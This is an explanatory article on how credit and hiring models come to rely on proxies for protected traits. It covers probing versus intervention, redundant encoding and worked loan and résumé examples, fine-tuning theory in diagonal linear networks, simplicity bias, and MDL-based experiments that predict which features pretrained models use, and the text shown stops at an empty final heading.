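# Which features retrained models rely on, and how proxies for protected traits are detected in credit and hiring

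## What features, proxies and retraining are

Banks use statistical models to estimate which borrowers will repay, and employers use them to sort job applications. Such a model takes in facts about a person and returns a number, such as a probability of default or a score for how well the person fits a job. A training procedure, not a person, derives the rule for calculating that number from past cases, and so determines which facts affect the number.

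Laws in many countries forbid or limit decisions based on race, sex, age and certain other characteristics, known as protected traits. Even when the data leaves out these traits, other facts about a person often carry much of the same information. A proxy is a fact, or a combination of facts, that carries information about a protected trait and can stand in for it. It takes testing to find out whether a given model depends on a proxy and whether it will still do so after someone trains it again on newer data, and this is harder than it looks.

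### Features and reliance

A feature is a property of the input that a model can use, such as the income column in a loan file or the presence of the word "captain" in a résumé. People usually choose the features. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes an employer who cannot assess every applicant completely and so looks at whether they attended a famous, expensive university. If few members of some racial groups attend such universities, choosing that feature can disadvantage those groups before any training starts. With text, people have less control over the features, because the model receives the whole résumé and can use any pattern of words in it.

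Reliance is how much a model's output changes when one feature changes and the rest stay fixed. If an analyst changes only the postcode in a loan file and runs the model again, and the predicted chance of default rises from 12% to 18%, the model relies on postcode, at least for that applicant.

People also mean other things when they call a variable important. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) lists several meanings, including how sensitive the output is to the variable (which is reliance) and how much the variable improves a model. These two quantities can differ. If two columns are nearly identical, deleting either one and refitting reduces accuracy by almost nothing, yet the original model's output may vary widely with whichever column it weighted.

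### Pretraining, fine-tuning and retraining

Training sets a simple credit model's weights from a table of past loans. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a bank whose system has learned from twenty years of such loans. If the bank fits the model again after another year of repayments, either from scratch or starting from the last version, it is retraining the model. Even if the columns and code stay the same, the retrained model may rely on different columns because the newer loans contain different patterns.

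Models that read text are usually trained in two stages. In pretraining, a network trains on a large amount of general text, without any lending or hiring task. It learns to turn a passage into a representation, the internal numbers that later parts of the network use. Fine-tuning then continues the training on data for a particular task.

In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) trained BigBird, a language model for long documents, on applications to US technology firms. The model learned to predict from the résumé and key details of the job whether the applicant got a callback, so it could learn whatever the recruiters favoured. They point out that if a recruiter was biased, a model can reproduce the bias through hobbies or writing style, which have nothing to do with the job.

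*De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) considers loan officers who rejected applicants from one ethnic group more often than their creditworthiness justified. A model trained on the officers' decisions may use location or property type to match those decisions more closely, even though race is not one of its inputs.

### Present, encoded, used

If an auditor reports that a résumé screener "has access to" gender, this could mean that the résumés contain enough clues to infer gender, that the network's internal representation retains enough of those clues to infer it, or that changing the clues would change the score. Only the last is a claim about reliance, but people often support it with evidence for the other two.

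A researcher can test whether information about gender is present in the résumés without using the screener, by training a separate classifier on them and measuring how well it predicts gender. Testing whether the screener's representation encodes that information requires a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's internal values as input. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of an English–French translation model. To find out whether its first layer carries information about the input language, a researcher feeds that layer's values to a probe, which at first guesses at random. The training procedure adjusts the probe after each error until the error rate settles. If the layer carried no such information, the error rate would stay high.

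A successful probe doesn't show whether a network uses the feature the probe detects. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense with 78 to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and did about as well on these networks as on those trained on mixed tenses.

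Much of this information came from pretraining. When the simplest network started from random word vectors instead of pretrained ones, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 84% to 60%. These networks were small by current standards, but one good counterexample is enough to show that a network can encode information without using it.

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states formally that a probe can recover a property from a representation even when changing that property has no effect on the classifier's output. Let $M$ be the property and $\hat{y}$ the output, and write $do(M=m)$ for setting $M$ to the value $m$ from outside instead of observing it. Changing $M$ has no effect when $P(\hat{y} \mid do(M=m))$ is the same for every value $m$.

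A failed probe is some evidence that a model does not rely on a property, and this inference is safer than inferring reliance from a successful probe. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) treats extractability, the ease of reading a property from the representation, as necessary but not sufficient for use. However, a simple probe can miss a property that a more flexible one would find.

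Showing that a model uses a piece of information requires an intervention. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation shifts as expected. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes one such technique, iterative nullspace projection, in which researchers repeatedly delete the directions in the representation from which a linear probe can read the property, then measure how behaviour changes. If behaviour doesn't change, the model may still have used the information, because Hu and colleagues note that later parts of a network can partly compensate for a component that researchers have knocked out.

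### Redundant encoding

*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) describes discrimination by "redundant encoding", in which a test that is equivalent in practice replaces an explicit test for group membership. Redlining, or refusing to do business with whole neighbourhoods, is a familiar example. Redundant encoding defeats what the paper calls "fairness through blindness", the policy of ignoring race or sex, because deleting a column from the data leaves every correlation among the other columns in place.

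Withholding a protected trait from a dataset can leave much of the information about it in the other variables. In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) withheld one protected trait at a time from a dataset of Boston mortgage applications and predicted it from the remaining variables. The predictions were scored by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.84 for age (above or below the local median) and 0.90 for marital status. The mortgage variables also predicted whether a borrower was Black better than postcode did, although postcode is the textbook proxy for race.

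Also deleting the variables that look like proxies does not solve the problem. Gillis simulated a lender that dropped race and the ten variables most correlated with it. The gap in median predicted risk between white and non-white borrowers shrank but did not close. Checking each variable's correlation separately misses the information that variables carry jointly. As *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* notes, several variables together can be closely related to a trait even when none of them is on its own.

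Gender can also be predicted from résumés after obvious markers are removed. Parasurama and Sedoc used 709,000 résumés, matching men and women on experience, education and skills. They then removed names, contact details, hobbies and words like "waitress". A BigBird classifier still predicted gender with an AUC of 0.82. Deleting more words lowered this to about 0.7 without reducing the callback model's performance, but deletions beyond that point began to reduce it.

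The amount of redundancy depends on the trait and the setting. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization* (2026) found gender highly recoverable from anonymised German résumés that language models had written, while classifiers trying to separate German from Turkish applicants did little better than chance. In Singapore, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, found that one language model recovered ethnicity almost perfectly from nameless résumés, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and only 0.13 once they had removed the extra details, spoken languages last. (They planted those cues themselves, drawing on common stereotypes, so the numbers measure how well models read such cues and not how often real applicants supply them.)

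Strong proxies matter most when the training labels are biased, because a model can reproduce a bias against a group only as far as it can identify the group's members. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) relabelled the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes as unfavourable in several standard datasets, then compared how often the model recognised truly favourable cases in each group. In a US income dataset, where the other columns predict gender with an AUC of 0.93, relabelling all such outcomes widened the gap between men and women from 8 to 55 percentage points. In a criminal-justice dataset, where the AUC for race is 0.69, the gap barely changed.

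Deletion still reduces disparities in some cases. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested it in four policy settings. Disparities fell somewhat in two (school crowdfunding and student outcomes), did not change in housing safety, and grew slightly in a model for inmates' mental health.

Gillis explains how removing race from a model's inputs can backfire. If colleges discriminate against minority applicants, then not having attended college is weaker evidence of low ability for them than for white applicants. A model with race as an input can weight college attendance differently for the two groups, while a model without it has to use the same weight for everyone.

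It is also unclear which features that correlate with a protected trait should count as objectionable. Income, for example, correlates with race but is also relevant to repayment. Barocas (2019) observes in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that there is no obvious level of correlation at which a relevant attribute becomes worrisome.

### An example with two postcodes

In an invented example, 1,000 people apply for loans, 500 from each of two groups. Postcode A is home to 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2, and everyone else lives in postcode B. The default rate is 20% in group 1 and 10% in group 2, and within each group it is the same in both postcodes.

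| | Postcode A | Postcode B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 400 applicants, 80 defaults | 100 applicants, 20 defaults | 500 applicants, 100 defaults (20%) |
| Group 2 | 100 applicants, 10 defaults | 400 applicants, 40 defaults | 500 applicants, 50 defaults (10%) |
| Total | 500 applicants, 90 defaults (18%) | 500 applicants, 60 defaults (12%) | 1,000 applicants, 150 defaults (15%) |

If we guess "group 1" for everyone in postcode A and "group 2" for everyone in postcode B, we are right for 800 of the 1,000 applicants, so postcode alone identifies the group 80% of the time.

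A lender could fit two models to this data. The first uses both group and postcode. It predicts 20% or 10% depending on group and ignores postcode, which adds no information once group is known. The second uses only postcode, because the lender deleted the group column. It predicts 18% in A and 12% in B, so deleting the column made the model rely on postcode.

The postcode-only model also gives everyone an inaccurate prediction. It predicts 18% for members of group 2 in postcode A, whose true rate is 10%, and 12% for members of group 1 in postcode B, whose true rate is 20%.

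*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) describes a bank with variables that predict default only because they are associated with divorce. These variables lose their predictive power once the model includes marital status. Formal tests for proxies build on this kind of comparison between models with and without the protected trait.

In discrimination law, disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected trait or a proxy for it. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. *Big Data and Discrimination* (2019) applies both doctrines to credit pricing, though what US lenders are liable for today depends on the current rules.

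A common measure of unequal outcomes is the adverse impact ratio, one group's approval rate divided by that of the comparison group. If the lender approves anyone whose predicted risk is below 15%, the postcode-only model approves everyone in B and no one in A. It therefore approves 20% of group 1 and 80% of group 2, a ratio of 0.25, even though group was never an input. Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, calls it a paradox that avoiding disparate treatment requires ignoring the trait while avoiding disparate impact requires considering it.

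### What each kind of evidence can show

Every number in the postcode example is known, but researchers studying real systems have to work from incomplete evidence. What they can conclude depends on how they got that evidence.

Theory can prove which features a training procedure will favour, but only for models that meet its assumptions, which a bank's model may not meet. Controlled experiments like that of Ravichander and colleagues can establish causes, because the experimenter decides what the training data contain, but most use small models and artificial tasks. Statistical tests on loan or applicant data can show how much of a variable's predictive value comes from its correlation with a protected trait, if someone has recorded the trait or can estimate it.

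Studies with full access to a lender come closest to real credit decisions. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) drew on every risk variable that a fintech platform used, along with its approvals and loan terms. But that platform could not lawfully ask about race, so the study worked with imputed demographics, here probabilities of group membership estimated from names and addresses, and any error in those carries over into the measured gaps. (Mortgages are different: US rules require lenders to collect applicants' race, ethnicity and sex.)

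Paired-application tests directly measure reliance on a cue to a protected trait by submitting two applications that differ only in that cue. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), language models quoted simulated loan applicants different interest rates depending on the race their alma mater hinted at. The study also found that the hint activated the same layers of the network as an explicit mention of race. That finding alone would show only that the models encoded race, but the difference in rates shows that they used it. Because the applicants were simulated, the test doesn't measure how many real borrowers any lender has treated this way.

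Published audits and court records cover systems that have been used on real people. They can show that selection rates differed between groups, but they often don't reveal which feature was responsible. Interviews with the people who build and check these models can explain why a firm tests for some things and not others, but they don't measure what the models rely on.

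## Theory of why fine-tuning favours some features over others

Suppose a loan file has three income columns: the applicant's income, the partner's income, and household income, which is the sum of the two. A model must learn a score that equals household income in every training case. It can do this by putting a weight of 1 on household income, a weight of 1 on each of the personal incomes, or some mixture. All of these fit the training data perfectly, so the data don't determine which one the lender gets. But they rely on different columns. If a new file gives the right household income but leaves the partner's income blank, a model that uses only household income scores it correctly, while one that adds up the personal incomes doesn't.

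Neural networks often have more adjustable weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and training ends at one of them. Researchers call the tendency to end at some solutions and not others implicit bias. ("Bias" here means a leaning towards certain solutions, not unfair treatment, although it can lead to unfair treatment.)

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out this leaning exactly for a very simple network trained by gradient descent, the standard procedure that repeatedly adjusts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Among all the perfect fits, gradient descent ends at the one that minimises a penalty, even though the training objective doesn't include one. If the weights start very large, the penalty is the sum of the squared coefficients (an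 $\ell_2$ penalty). If they start close to zero, it is the sum of the absolute values (an $\ell_1$ penalty). In the income example, minimising the $\ell_1$ penalty puts all the weight on household income, because one coefficient of 1 gives a smaller penalty than two. Minimising the $\ell_2$ penalty spreads the weight, with 2/3 on household income and 1/3 on each personal income.

### Lazy and rich training

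These two penalties correspond to two ways a network can learn. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) defines lazy training as the case where a network behaves throughout training like its linear approximation at the starting weights. Its internal features barely change, and training only alters how the network combines them. In rich training, the features change to suit the task.

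Rich training helps when only a few features matter. In Woodworth and colleagues' simple network, the number of examples rich training needs grows with the number of relevant features times the logarithm of the total number of features, while the number lazy training needs grows with the total. Chizat and colleagues found that standard image networks did worse as training became lazier, so lazy training is unlikely to explain why such networks work well. But fully rich behaviour can require extremely small starting weights, and real networks probably fall between rich and lazy.

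### How pretraining changes the penalty

Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so its implicit bias depends on what the network learned before. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) derives this dependence for diagonal linear networks. Such a network gives each feature its own first-layer weight $w$ and readout (second-layer) weight $v$. It multiplies each feature by the coefficient $wv$ and sums the results. (The full version subtracts a second product from the first, so that a coefficient can start at zero and move in either direction.) The network can compute only what ordinary linear regression can, but it learns differently.

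For a given error signal, gradient descent changes the product $wv$ at a speed proportional to $w^2 + v^2$, so the model learns a feature with large weights faster than one with small weights.

In Anguita and colleagues' setup, the network first fits a pretraining task. They then keep the first layer, reset every readout weight to a chosen value, and balance the two products so that the output starts at zero again. This erases the old coefficients but keeps each feature's first-layer weight, which is larger for features that had large coefficients. Those features therefore have an advantage in fine-tuning.

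The theorem turns this head start into a penalty. If fine-tuning reaches zero training error, it ends at the fit that minimises the sum of $q_{k_d}(\beta_d)$ over all features $d$, where $\beta_d$ is the new coefficient and

$$q_k(z) = \frac{\sqrt{k}}{4}\left(r\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\,r + 1 - \sqrt{1 + r^2}\right), \qquad r = \frac{2z}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

The number $k_d$ carries the influence of pretraining:

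$$k_d = \left(2c(1+\lambda)\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + (\hat\beta_d/c)^2}\right) + \gamma^2\right)^2.$$

Here $\hat\beta_d$ is the feature's coefficient after pretraining. The initialisation scale $c$ is the overall size of the weights before pretraining. The relative scale $\lambda$ runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the first layer starts out larger than the readout. The readout scale $\gamma$ is the value the readout weights return to before fine-tuning. A larger $\hat\beta_d$ gives a larger $k_d$, which makes the penalty flatter, so the same new coefficient is penalised less on a feature that pretraining used heavily.

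### Two features that fit equally well

Suppose everyone in a hiring dataset has worked without a break since graduating. Years since graduation and years of experience are then identical columns, and a screening model could use either. The two differ for applicants who took time off, and years since graduation is a proxy for age. Suppose also that pretraining gave years since graduation a coefficient of 1 and experience a coefficient of 0. The numbers below are calculated from Anguita and colleagues' formula and do not appear in their paper.

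Because the columns are identical, only the sum of the two new coefficients affects the fit. At the minimum, shifting a little weight from one column to the other cannot lower the total penalty, so the two penalties must have equal slopes. The slope of $q_k$ is $\tfrac12\,\mathrm{arcsinh}(2z/\sqrt{k})$, and setting the slopes equal gives

$$\frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2} = \frac{\sqrt{k_1}}{\sqrt{k_2}}.$$

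With the relative scale at 0, the weights divide as follows.

| Initialisation scale $c$ | Readout scale $\gamma$ | $\sqrt{k}$, years since graduation | $\sqrt{k}$, experience | Share of weight on years since graduation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.83 | 4.00 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 2.21 | 0.40 | 85% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 2.02 | 0.04 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 102.21 | 100.40 | 50% |

Smaller starting weights strengthen the influence of pretraining, because a feature that pretraining never used keeps its tiny starting weight while the other has grown. A large readout scale wipes out the difference by giving both features the same large boost. (The derivation in the paper's appendix implies $2\gamma^2$ where the theorem has $\gamma^2$. The last row comes to about 50% either way.)

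So two screeners with the same training data and the same accuracy on it could treat an applicant with a ten-year career break quite differently. This difference would not show up in the fine-tuning data, because the columns never conflict there.

### Three scales and four regimes

The relative scale $\lambda$ has no effect in this example whenever the readout scale is zero, because it multiplies both values of $\sqrt{k}$ by the same factor. It matters when one feature is stronger than the other. Suppose the employer records experience in half-years, which doubles the numbers, so experience needs only half the coefficient for the same effect. With $c = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0$, by the same formula, years since graduation supplies 57% of the prediction at $\lambda = 0.99$, 55% at $\lambda = 0$, and only 12% at $\lambda = -0.99$. As $\lambda$ nears −1, the penalty approaches $\ell_1$, which favours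 the feature that needs the smaller coefficient, whatever happened in pretraining.

Anguita and colleagues describe four fine-tuning regimes. These differ in whether fine-tuning favours a small set of features (rich) or not (lazy), and in whether pretraining influences which features are favoured. They compare the regimes on three kinds of fine-tuning task.

| Regime | Settings that produce it | Penalty | Task where it did best |
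|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | $\lambda$ near −1, small $\gamma$ | Absolute size of each coefficient | Uses none of the pretraining features |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Small $c$, $\lambda$ near 1 | Squared coefficient divided by the size of the pretrained one | Uses the same features as pretraining |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Large $c$ or large $\gamma$ | Squared coefficient | None of the three |
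| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Small $c$ and $\gamma$, intermediate $\lambda$ | In between | Uses a few of the pretraining features |

No setting gives both the strongest preference for few features and the strongest dependence on pretraining. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, had already found this trade-off for networks that start pretraining with tiny weights. In the intermediate case, which they call nested feature selection, fine-tuning picks a small subset of the features the network learned in pretraining.

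### Limits of the theory and checks on larger networks

The theorem covers linear maps trained to zero error, so it doesn't apply to decision trees or to models whose developers stop training early to avoid fitting noise. In the theorem, each feature is also a separate input column, whereas a language model has to build its features from words.

Another weakness of the comparison of regimes is that Anguita and colleagues calculated how well each would do on new data using the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. When they trained diagonal networks with 5,000 inputs as a check, the results matched the predicted curves. The penalty, and therefore the two-feature calculation, doesn't depend on the replica method.

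They also tested the three scales on ResNet-18, a standard image network. They pretrained it on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and fine-tuned it to tell the other two apart. Shrinking the early layers' weights relative to the rest before pretraining (a stand-in for negative $\lambda$) improved accuracy after fine-tuning, though individual settings did not always rank in a consistent order. Enlarging all the weights reduced accuracy, and shrinking the readout helped at intermediate sample sizes. Shrinking the early layers' weights still helped when they fine-tuned on photographs of house numbers, switched to a different optimiser, or split the classes 60/40.

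A one-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, learned addition and multiplication modulo several numbers. Smaller starting weights in its first layer generally lowered the error after fine-tuning. Tasks whose modulus had only new prime factors were noticeably harder, as expected if the network was reusing what it had learned.

These results support the claim that the scales matter outside linear networks. They are weaker evidence about which features a network will rely on, because the ResNet experiments measured accuracy and how much of the pretrained representation survived, but did not test which of two equally good features a network would use.

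The same settings may not work for every model. Lippl and Lindsey found that shrinking all the weights between pretraining and fine-tuning helped ResNets, while any rescaling hurt vision transformers, which already seemed to be in the nested regime. *Get rich quick* (2024) reports that linear networks learn features rapidly only when their layers start in balance, while nonlinear networks can learn them faster when an initial imbalance speeds up the early layers. A developer would probably have to test a particular model to know which regime it is in.

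### When fine-tuning keeps the old coefficients

The modelling choice to reset the output to zero affects the prediction. A lender that retrains from the last version of its model starts instead with the old coefficients. In *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) analyse this case in the limit where the two layers start almost perfectly balanced.

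To a first approximation, the size of the old coefficient no longer matters. A feature the old model didn't use adds $|\beta|$ to the penalty, as it would under the $\ell_1$ penalty. A feature it did use adds nothing if its coefficient keeps its sign, and $2|\beta|$ if the sign flips. In the hiring example, years since graduation would get all the weight if its old coefficient had the right sign, however small it was. If the sign was wrong, experience would get all the weight.

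The free pass extends to features that are irrelevant to the new task. Declèves and colleagues show that with noisy data and a well-chosen stopping point, training finds all the relevant features before it adds any new irrelevant ones. Irrelevant features inherited from the old model can remain, though, and in general a larger sample does not guarantee their removal. Weighted Lasso, a regression method with an explicit penalty on every coefficient, removes them under suitable conditions. (With noise-free data and enough examples, fine-tuning removes them too.)

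If this carries over to real models, retraining a model from its previous version could preserve its reliance on a proxy that is no longer useful. Whether it carries over is very uncertain. The guarantees assume that the features are statistically independent of one another, but a proxy matters because it is correlated with other variables.

Pretraining can also pass on noise. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) studies very wide networks, in which pretraining amplifies the combination of inputs that predicted the pretraining labels. At least in the paper's linear model, this helps whenever the new task overlaps with the old one, provided there is plenty of pretraining data. If pretraining data is scarce, the network also amplifies chance patterns in the sample and can perform worse than one trained from scratch.

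### Simplicity bias

All the features so far were equally easy to compute. In text and images, some features are much easier to compute than others, and networks tend to learn simple rules rather than complex ones, which is called simplicity bias. This bias becomes a problem when the target feature, which determines the label, is harder to compute than a spurious feature, which only correlates with the label in the training data.

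*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an extreme case from 2020. Shah and colleagues joined pairs of images, with a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a car or truck in the other. Either half alone predicted the label perfectly. Every network they trained in the ordinary way used only the digit, and replacing the vehicle didn't change the output. The 2026 paper presents a way to recover networks that do use the vehicle, by singling out the most important components of what training learns, so the preference for the digit isn't inevitable.

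A spurious feature that is only partly reliable can still win. For a linear model, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives the condition

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c,$$

where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the spurious and target features in the input and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. If it agrees 90% of the time, it dominates once it is more than 1.25 times as strong as the target feature. At 60% agreement, it would have to be more than five times as strong.

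The optimiser also affects which features a model favours. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with Muon, an optimiser that learns features at more even rates, on digit images with a spurious pixel. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, but ordinary gradient descent did better when it was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature and training concentrated on it.

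The amount of data can also change which feature wins. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. A rule has a fixed cost, the number of bits needed to describe it, plus a cost for every training example that it predicts imperfectly. With little data the fixed cost dominates and the simple rule wins. The more accurate rule takes over at

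$$N^* = \frac{\text{extra bits to describe the complex rule}}{\text{bits it saves per example}}.$$

In an invented example, a rule based on job history takes 3,000 more bits to describe than one based on postcode but saves 0.05 bits per loan, so the model would switch from postcode to job history at 60,000 loans. If a lender's loan book grew past that point, its retrained model could change features even though its borrowers had not changed.

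Marty and colleagues tested the prediction on images of digits with spurious colours and watermarks. Across their settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks moved gradually from one feature to the other. More data did not always make the model more robust. In one set-up it moved networks from colour to the shape of the digit, the target feature, but in another it moved them from shape to the watermarks, which were complicated and highly predictive only in the training environments. By the same reasoning, a model could learn a complicated combination of columns that identifies a group once the dataset is large enough, if the combination improves prediction.

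They suggest that fine-tuning can adopt a feature with fewer examples if the network already partly learned it during pretraining. If so, how easily a feature can be extracted from the pretrained representation would help predict how much the fine-tuned model relies on it. Their experiments don't test this, because their networks started from random weights.

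## Experiments that predict reliance from the pretrained representation

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested whether the extractability of features before fine-tuning predicts which ones a language model relies on afterwards.

Lovering and colleagues started from a puzzle about BERT, a language network from 2018. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence follows from another, BERT wrongly treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences share all their words. This shortcut usually worked in training, where 90% of the sentence pairs with such overlap were labeled "entailment". But BERT's representation also encoded the information needed to avoid the mistake, since probes could recover who did what to whom from it with over 90% accuracy. Their explanation was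 that the fine-tuned model relied on word overlap because it is much easier to extract.

### Measuring extractability in bits

A probe's final accuracy is a poor measure of how easy a feature was to learn, because a probe with enough examples may reach 99% on both easy and hard features. Minimum description length (MDL) also counts the errors the probe makes while learning. In the MDL setup, a hypothetical sender has both the inputs and their labels, and a receiver has only the inputs. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible.

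1. The sender divides the data into blocks of increasing size. Lovering and colleagues began with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the block size as they went.
2. The sender transmits the first block of labels without any help, which costs one bit for each yes/no label.
3. Both sides train the same probe on all the labels sent so far.
4. The probe assigns a probability to each label in the next block. Sending a label costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the probe gave to the correct answer. Confident correct predictions cost almost nothing, and confident wrong ones cost a lot.
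5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until they run out of data.

As a formula,

$$\mathrm{MDL} = n_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{B}\;\sum_{j \in \text{block } i} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_j \mid x_j),$$

where $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, $B$ is the number of blocks, and $p_{i-1}$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before block $i$.

In an invented example with 800 labels, one probe learns an easy feature almost immediately and another takes longer to learn a hard one.

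| | First 100 labels | Next 100 | Next 200 | Last 400 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy feature: probability of the correct label | no probe yet | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | |
| Easy feature: bits | 100 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 110 |
| Hard feature: probability of the correct label | no probe yet | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.99 | |
| Hard feature: bits | 100 | 73.7 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 244 |

Both probes end up equally good, but the hard feature requires more than twice as many bits. A feature that the probe never learns well would require even more, because errors would continue to add bits in the largest blocks. MDL therefore reflects final accuracy as well as ease of learning.

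Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, applied the measure to probing. They compared probes for real parts of speech with probes for meaningless labels assigned to words at random. On the lowest layer of a language network, accuracy was 93.7% for the real labels and 96.3% for the meaningless ones, so judging by accuracy alone, the network would seem to encode the meaningless labels better. MDL gave a more sensible ranking, with the real labels requiring 173,000 bits and the meaningless ones 302,000.

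Probing normally leaves the network frozen, but Lovering and colleagues let the training change every weight, including the pretrained ones. Their MDL therefore measures how fast the whole network learns a feature during further training. This probably makes it a better predictor of fine-tuning, which is almost the same process, but it is a less direct measure of what the representation already contains.

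### Four kinds of training example

Suppose an employer wants to hire forklift drivers, and the correct decision depends only on whether the applicant has a licence. In past applications, most people with a licence had learned to drive in the military. The licence is the target feature. Military service is a spurious feature, and also a proxy for sex, because most veterans are men. Every application falls into one of four partitions, depending on whether the applicant has a licence and whether they served in the military.

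| | Served in the military | Did not serve |
|---|---|---|
| Has a licence | Both (hire) | Target-only (hire) |
| Has no licence | Spurious-only (reject) | Neither (reject) |

If the training data contains only "both" and "neither" applications, the two features always occur together, and a model could use either. Spurious-only applications are evidence against using military service, and the spurious-only rate is their share of the training data. Lovering and colleagues measured a trained model's error rate on spurious-only test examples to see whether the model relied on the spurious feature alone.

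They expected a model to need less of this counter-evidence when the target feature was easier to extract than the spurious one. They measured relative extractability by the ratio MDL(spurious) / MDL(target), which is above 1 when the target is easier to extract.

### The synthetic task

In the first experiment, Lovering and colleagues used sequences of ten numbers drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. They chose four target features of differing difficulty.

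| Target feature | Bits for the spurious feature (thousands) | Bits for the target feature (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| The number 1 occurs | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| The sequence begins with a repeated number | 0.42 | 175.7 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are the same | 0.37 | 242.2 |
| The first and last numbers are the same | 0.37 | 397.6 |

Each training set had 200,000 examples, split evenly between "both" and "neither". Spurious-only examples then replaced 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of these, and a small recurrent network was trained on the result.

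When the target was the presence of the number 1, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples (200 of 200,000) were spurious-only. When the target was a match between the first and last numbers, which took about a thousand times as many bits as the spurious feature, the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples were spurious-only.

The size of this gap is partly an artefact. Sending 200,000 yes/no labels without a probe would take 200,000 bits, but the two hardest features took more than that because the probes overfitted the small early blocks and then made confident wrong predictions. The ranking of the four features is therefore more reliable than the thousandfold gap. This network also had no pretraining, so the experiment shows that ease of learning matters, but it can't show that a pretrained representation determines what is easy to learn.

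### The language task

The second experiment did use pretrained models, which Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The sentences were generated from templates. The target feature was whether the sentence obeyed a grammatical rule, such as subject-verb agreement. The spurious features were simpler properties, such as sentence length, tense or the presence of certain words. Combining these gave 20 datasets, each with 2,000 training examples before the counter-evidence was added.

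For each dataset and model, they recorded the lowest spurious-only rate at which the model got almost everything right (F-score above 0.99). They then ranked the datasets by this rate and by extractability, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is −1 when one ranking exactly reverses the other.

| Model | Correlation with bits for the target alone | Correlation with bits for the spurious feature alone | Correlation with the ratio |
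|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.44 | −0.71 | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | −0.73 | −0.74 |
| T5 | 0.48 | −0.27 | −0.67 |
| Recurrent network with GloVe word vectors | 0.36 | −0.49 | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.50 |

The hypothesis predicts the negative correlations with the ratio. In some cases where the target was the easier feature, the models did not rely on the spurious feature even at a spurious-only rate of 0%, when the training data favoured neither feature.

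The table also shows that the spurious feature often provides most of the predictive power. For RoBERTa, knowing how easy the spurious feature was to extract worked almost as well as knowing the ratio, but for T5 neither feature predicted well by itself.

The result for the pretrained transformers also held when Lovering and colleagues measured ease of learning by the area under the validation loss curve instead of MDL. The correlations with the ratio were between −0.56 and −0.81 for BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2. For the GloVe network the correlation disappeared (0.02), perhaps because the network could learn only 11 of the 20 target features even in isolation.

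### What spurious-only examples can't teach

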